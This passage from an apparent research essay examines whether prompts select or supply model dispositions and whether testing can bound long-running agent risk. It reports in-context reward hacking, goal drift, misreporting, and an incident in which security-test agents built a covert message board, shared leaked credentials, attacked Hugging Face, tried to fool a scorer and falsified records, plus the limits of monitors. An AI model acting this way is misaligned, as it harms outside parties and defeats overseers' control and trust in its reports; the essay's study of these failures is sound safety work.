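Arora and colleagues tried to measure whether training removes a behaviour or only masks it. In the formula for the log odds, masking a behaviour lowers b, while removing it brings γ to zero, so that adding examples no longer makes the behaviour more likely. If b falls from −12 to −15 in the worked example, the turning point moves from 64 examples to 100, whereas if γ is zero, no number of examples is enough to reach it. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction-tuning and found that the training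 had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back almost completely.

They also trained small networks on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. A little fine-tuning changed the starting odds a lot but changed the networks' knowledge of the other sources much less. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before examples in the prompt stopped bringing those sources back. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also made the networks worse at predicting all five sources, including the favoured one. Masking is therefore a common result of light training, but not every method produces it.

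Even for Llama, the result supports Petrov and colleagues less than it seems to. The switched labels in Bigelow and colleagues' test, which the model had to work out from the prompt, also had a γ above zero. A positive γ shows that a model can pick up a behaviour from examples after alignment training, but not that the behaviour was already complete in the weights.

### Shifts in the context and shifts in the weights

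Fine-tuning can also hide good behaviour, which examples then bring back. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on one set of 1,000 harmless answers at a time. The answers in one set recommended keeping and sharing research data so that others could check the results. After training on them, the models were more likely to recommend keeping and sharing the private data of an app's users. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. Fine-tuning on answers about selecting farm animals by sex raised misaligned answers about gender equality among people from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

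Putting between 2 and 32 examples of good answers in the context removed nearly all of this effect, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. An instruction to remember that the right behaviour depends on the situation helped much less, and on some tasks made things worse. On the selection view, the fine-tuning had made the character of a careful adviser less likely, and the examples made it likely again. This is more plausible than the models learning about privacy from the prompt, because a few examples were enough and the models had answered well before the fine-tuning.

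| | Shift from the context | Shift from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ends when the text leaves the context, and can fade sooner | Continues in every new conversation |
| Reversal | Removing the text reverses it. A system message marking the text as untrusted cut misaligned answers from 40–56% to none in Liu and colleagues' tests | Takes more training or a copy of the old weights. Good examples suppress it while they are in the context |
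| Spread | To unrelated subjects in Gemini and Grok, but not in several other models | Broad in emergent misalignment, mostly narrow in context confusion |

An agent that saves notes can carry a shift in its context from one session to the next, which is one way its goals might drift.

The last row shows that the breadth of a shift doesn't depend on whether it comes from the weights or the context. Bakman and colleagues looked inside their fine-tuned models for the direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, and found that the directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety were almost unrelated. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 would mean identical) even when the training data differed. Broad misalignment therefore looks more like a single character, and narrow misalignment more like separate habits.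 If fine-tuning can produce both, examples in a prompt might too, so the results for Gemini's reckless adviser may not hold for every set of examples.

### An experiment with invented characters

Nobody can list the characters in a large model's training text, so researchers would have to start with smaller networks and data they had generated themselves, as Genewein and colleagues did with coins. They could write simple stories in which a character repeatedly decides whether to tell the truth and whether to share money. Half of the characters would tell the truth and share the money, each 90% of the time. The other half would lie and keep the money, also each 90% of the time, so no character would be reliably honest and stingy.

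To test whether the network can learn a new combination of traits, the researchers would prompt it with examples of someone who always tells the truth and always keeps the money. An honest and generous character does both 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and so does a lying and stingy one (0.1 × 0.9), so the examples favour neither. If the network only selects among the trained characters, it will stay at even odds between these two and produce the new combination 9% of the time, however many examples it gets. A network that can learn the combination from its context should instead approach 100%.

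A test for breadth would give the network examples that show only honesty, then measure how often it shares money. After three honest choices, the odds are 729 to 1 that the character is the generous one, so a network that selects a learned character will share about 90% of the time. A network that learns only a rule about honesty from the examples will share about half the time. The examples might also first select a character and then change it, so that the network shares after a few examples of honesty but learns to be honest and stingy after a hundred examples of both.

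A copy of the network would be trained on the same examples instead of reading them in a prompt. The researchers would test both networks again, first with a long stretch of neutral text after the examples and then with the examples removed. Once the examples are gone, the prompted network should go back to even odds, whatever it did before. If it kept up the new combination through the neutral text, then while it could still read the examples, it behaved like a network whose values had changed.

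If examples of honesty alone also made the network generous, it would be hard for a defender of selection to argue that it had learned honesty and stinginess as separate traits and merely selected both. Large models have been trained on text describing almost every mixture of familiar traits, so researchers could invent the traits as well, for example a character who never recommends anything blue and always defends the second of two options. If a model kept to both habits on subjects that the examples didn't cover, it would be hard to say which learned character it had selected.

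## Whether the risk from long-running agents can be bounded by testing the model

A tester chooses what a model reads, but an agent that works for days or weeks mostly reads its own text, the results of its actions, and whatever other people and programs send it. Developers would like to test the model thoroughly before release and conclude that no agent built on it will do anything much worse than it did in the tests. That conclusion would follow if context could only select among skills and dispositions the model acquired in training, because the tests could then cover all of them.

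### The bound as a maximum over contexts

Let H(c) be the expected harm from the model's next action when its context is c. After each step, the context gains the agent's action aₜ and the observation oₜ that comes back:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Let R be the set of contexts that the agent can reach in this way while it is deployed, and T the set that the testers tried. The hoped-for bound is

the highest H(c) in R ≤ the highest H(c) in T + m,

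where m is a safety margin. Tests for dangerous capabilities rely on a similar inequality, but there a user picks the set-up. Here the agent and its surroundings produce the contexts as they go.

Testers can't try every possible context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are 10^5,000,000 possible texts, and doubling the window squares that number. On the selection view, testers need only one context that brings out each skill or disposition the model has. If training built K of these and every context picks one, then the highest H in R can't exceed the highest among those K.

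This argument fails if an agent can chain skills together, as Tong and colleagues allow. With 100 skills, a 20-step plan has 10^40 possible sequences, and some may do harm that no single step would. On the supply view, H also depends on the content of the context, so one untested document could raise it. If selecting and learning differ in degree, testers need to know how quickly H rises with experience.

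The context window limits only what the agent reads at one time. The agent can save notes and read them in later sessions, so its history can be far longer than the window. With memory outside the context, a frozen model can carry out computations of any length, as the Gemini experiment showed. Tools bring in web pages and files that testers can't list in advance. When agents exchange messages, each one's R also includes anything the others can discover and write down.

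### How conduct changes over a long run

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It usually develops in training, but in 2024 several groups, including one led by Alexander Pan, described in-context reward hacking, which needs no change to the weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model repeatedly revised an essay using scores and comments from a model acting as judge. The concern was that the scores would keep rising while human readers saw no improvement. GPT-4 reward-hacked less than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 did so less when the writing and judging models didn't see the same history.

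*COBALT* (2026) tested newer models on 184 programming problems. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two test cases in each problem, so that no correct program could pass them, then let the models revise their programs for up to eight rounds. All six models, including GPT-5, got worse. For most of them, the largest drop came as soon as they saw a false test, so even a two-round evaluation would have caught much of the decline. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse in later rounds, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. The models seldom wrote obvious cheats. More often they decided that they had misread the problem and solved a different one. A programmer who trusted a client's tests might do the same, so this is as much evidence of misplaced trust as of gaming a score.

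Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal it was given. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News stories and emails pushed them toward the other goal, but never told them to change. The drift score is

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

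where φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure and φ_e is the share with pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, agents told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

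Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did drift. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had other models take over with its record in their contexts. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, drifted further from the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. In a harder version, where the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held.

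In the stock-trading results, models that passed a test in contexts they had written themselves failed in a context that another agent had written. This is a direct counterexample to the hope that testing a model can bound the risk from long-running agents, although there were only ten runs per condition and an inherited record had quite a different effect in a simulated emergency room. A defender of the selection view can say that the record selected the character of a careless trader, but testers would still have had to include such a record to find this out.

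Much longer runs are harder to study. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for running many agents together, lists as an open question whether behavior seen in tests persists over weeks or months of operation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses keeping an agent on course by dividing a long goal into smaller ones and by having the agent periodically reassess its actions. The review found no benchmark that measures whether either method preserves a goal over hours or days.

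### The message board at OpenAI

The most informative case so far was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. METR and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research reconstruct what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

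On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a software service they all used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

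Most of the agents seem to have been looking for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the scorer worked. According to an AI classifier, 97 of 100 sampled agents that joined during the busiest hour mentioned this kind of information as a reason, but the investigators had little time to check the classifier's results.

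The model's weights partly explain this behavior. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing systems outside its task and for improvising ways to contact other agents. Difficult tasks brought this out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a test with a low token limit would have understated the problem.

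### What the shared context added

A thorough test of single agents could have found their willingness to cheat, and OpenAI staff had seen agents using a similar message board in May. But testing agents singly could not have shown what they would learn from one another. On July 10, for example, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. It posted these credentials, which no model had in its weights, for the other agents.

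The board also made new kinds of experiment possible. Some agents that were running out of budget agreed to try things that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent gains nothing from a result that arrives after its run has ended. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it were very long-lived.

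Agents passed knowledge to one another. About ten hours after the board began, its founder sent a file of findings to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others.

The board also seems to have changed what agents were willing to do. On July 11, after one agent had shown that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it" and continued. This resembles how examples in a prompt shift the values a model expresses, except that here other agents supplied the examples. Agents occasionally used the board to encourage restraint too. One asked the others before emailing a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea after another objected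 that this would be social engineering.

The 90% figure covers only 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, and most agents reached the board because they were looking for ways around their tasks, so it is not a rate for agents in general. METR cautions that, without further experiments, it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The investigators could not run such experiments on the research model because they had no access to it.

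Researchers could run such an experiment safely in a sealed copy of the environment, with harmless targets. They would give four groups of agents the same impossible tasks and the same number of tokens. One group would work alone, one would read a board containing only useful facts, such as passwords, one would read only messages about what other agents were doing, and one would read both. Suppose that 5% of the agents working alone broke the rules, compared with 15% of those given facts, 40% of those given messages about other agents and 90% of those given both. Most of the increase would then have come from the example of other agents, and removing passwords from the board would not be enough to prevent it.

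Shared context also makes rare behaviour matter more. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board by itself, and most others would join a board they came across. A test of 300 isolated agents has only a 3% chance of including one that starts a board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance is about 86%, and a single board is enough for the behaviour to spread to most of the agents that find it.

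### Reasons to expect less from long contexts

Long runs often make agents less effective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. Agents on Continual Learning Bench overreacted to their latest results. Agents that fail in these ways seem unlikely to carry out a long-term plan to do harm.

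OpenAI's agents made a mistake of this kind. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and submitting those answers would have been enough. Instead, they spent the following days trying to fool a check of their records that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up. The false belief that this check existed had spread through the board to hundreds of agents as efficiently as the credentials had.

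But an agent can lose track of a restriction and still be good at its task. *The Horizon Gap* cites work showing that condensing a long context can silently drop the safety rules an agent received at the start, because nothing in the task has called for them recently. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to hold a goal over a long context currently limits the risk from deception, but the newer models they tested held their goals much better than older ones, so this protection may weaken.

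A second reason for optimism is that people can delete a context, though this removes only what the agents learned and not the tendency in the weights that led them to write it down. On July 6, before the attack, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it replaced the shared service, but agents had built another by July 8.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production prompt and harness could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that context can lower risk as well as raise it, and that a test with a bare prompt can overstate the danger of a finished product. The experiments don't establish that the prompt would keep working after an agent had read thousands of messages from other agents that were ignoring their instructions.

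### Bounds that remain possible

Developers can still limit the risk in other ways, but how much each limit is worth depends partly on which view is right.

| Possible bound | If context only selects | If context can supply | If the two differ by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on context and memory | Make some dispositions harder to reach, but remove none | Cap how much an agent can pick up | Keep the agent within the range of experience tested |
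| Tests at deployment length | Help find rarely selected behaviour | Cover only the information included in the test | Hold up to the length tested |
| Measured gain per unit of experience | Should level off at the best trained skill | May jump with a single discovery | Supports a forecast if the curve is smooth |
| Inspection of saved notes | Reveals text that favours a bad disposition | Reveals new facts and methods | Reveals both, but not how strongly the model will respond |

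A limit on memory must be very strict to keep out a dangerous fact, because even a brief note can hold a password or a short procedure. The limit must also cover every place where an agent can leave text. When the containers (isolated computers) that some of OpenAI's agents worked on were reset during the run, the agents' memory returned to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board.

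Testing an agent for as long as it will be deployed takes a lot of compute and time. If 1% of runs go badly wrong, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 20 million tokens per run, that is 6 billion tokens. An agent meant to run for six months would also need a six-month test, unless its early behaviour predicts its later behaviour, which *Emergence World* lists as another open question. Such a test can itself be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

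Developers could make shorter tests more useful by measuring how much an agent improves with experience. Suppose an agent succeeds at a stand-in for a harmful task 10% of the time after 10 jobs, 14% after 100 and 18% after 1,000. If it keeps gaining 4 points with each tenfold increase, it will reach 22% after 10,000 jobs. Developers could then retrain the model or clear the agent's memory before its success rate passed a chosen level. Such forecasts are still rough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which agents' behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but gives that figure only as an order of magnitude. A forecast that assumed smooth improvement would also have missed the jump on July 11, which followed one discovery.

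Notes have an advantage over weights because people can read them, but the OpenAI case shows how much reading this can involve. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from the July run until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The outside investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, though they often found its analysis unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

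A developer can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This check is useful on all three views because it doesn't depend on whether an ability came from the weights or the context. But the reviewer is also a model with a context, and it can stop only the actions it recognises as dangerous.
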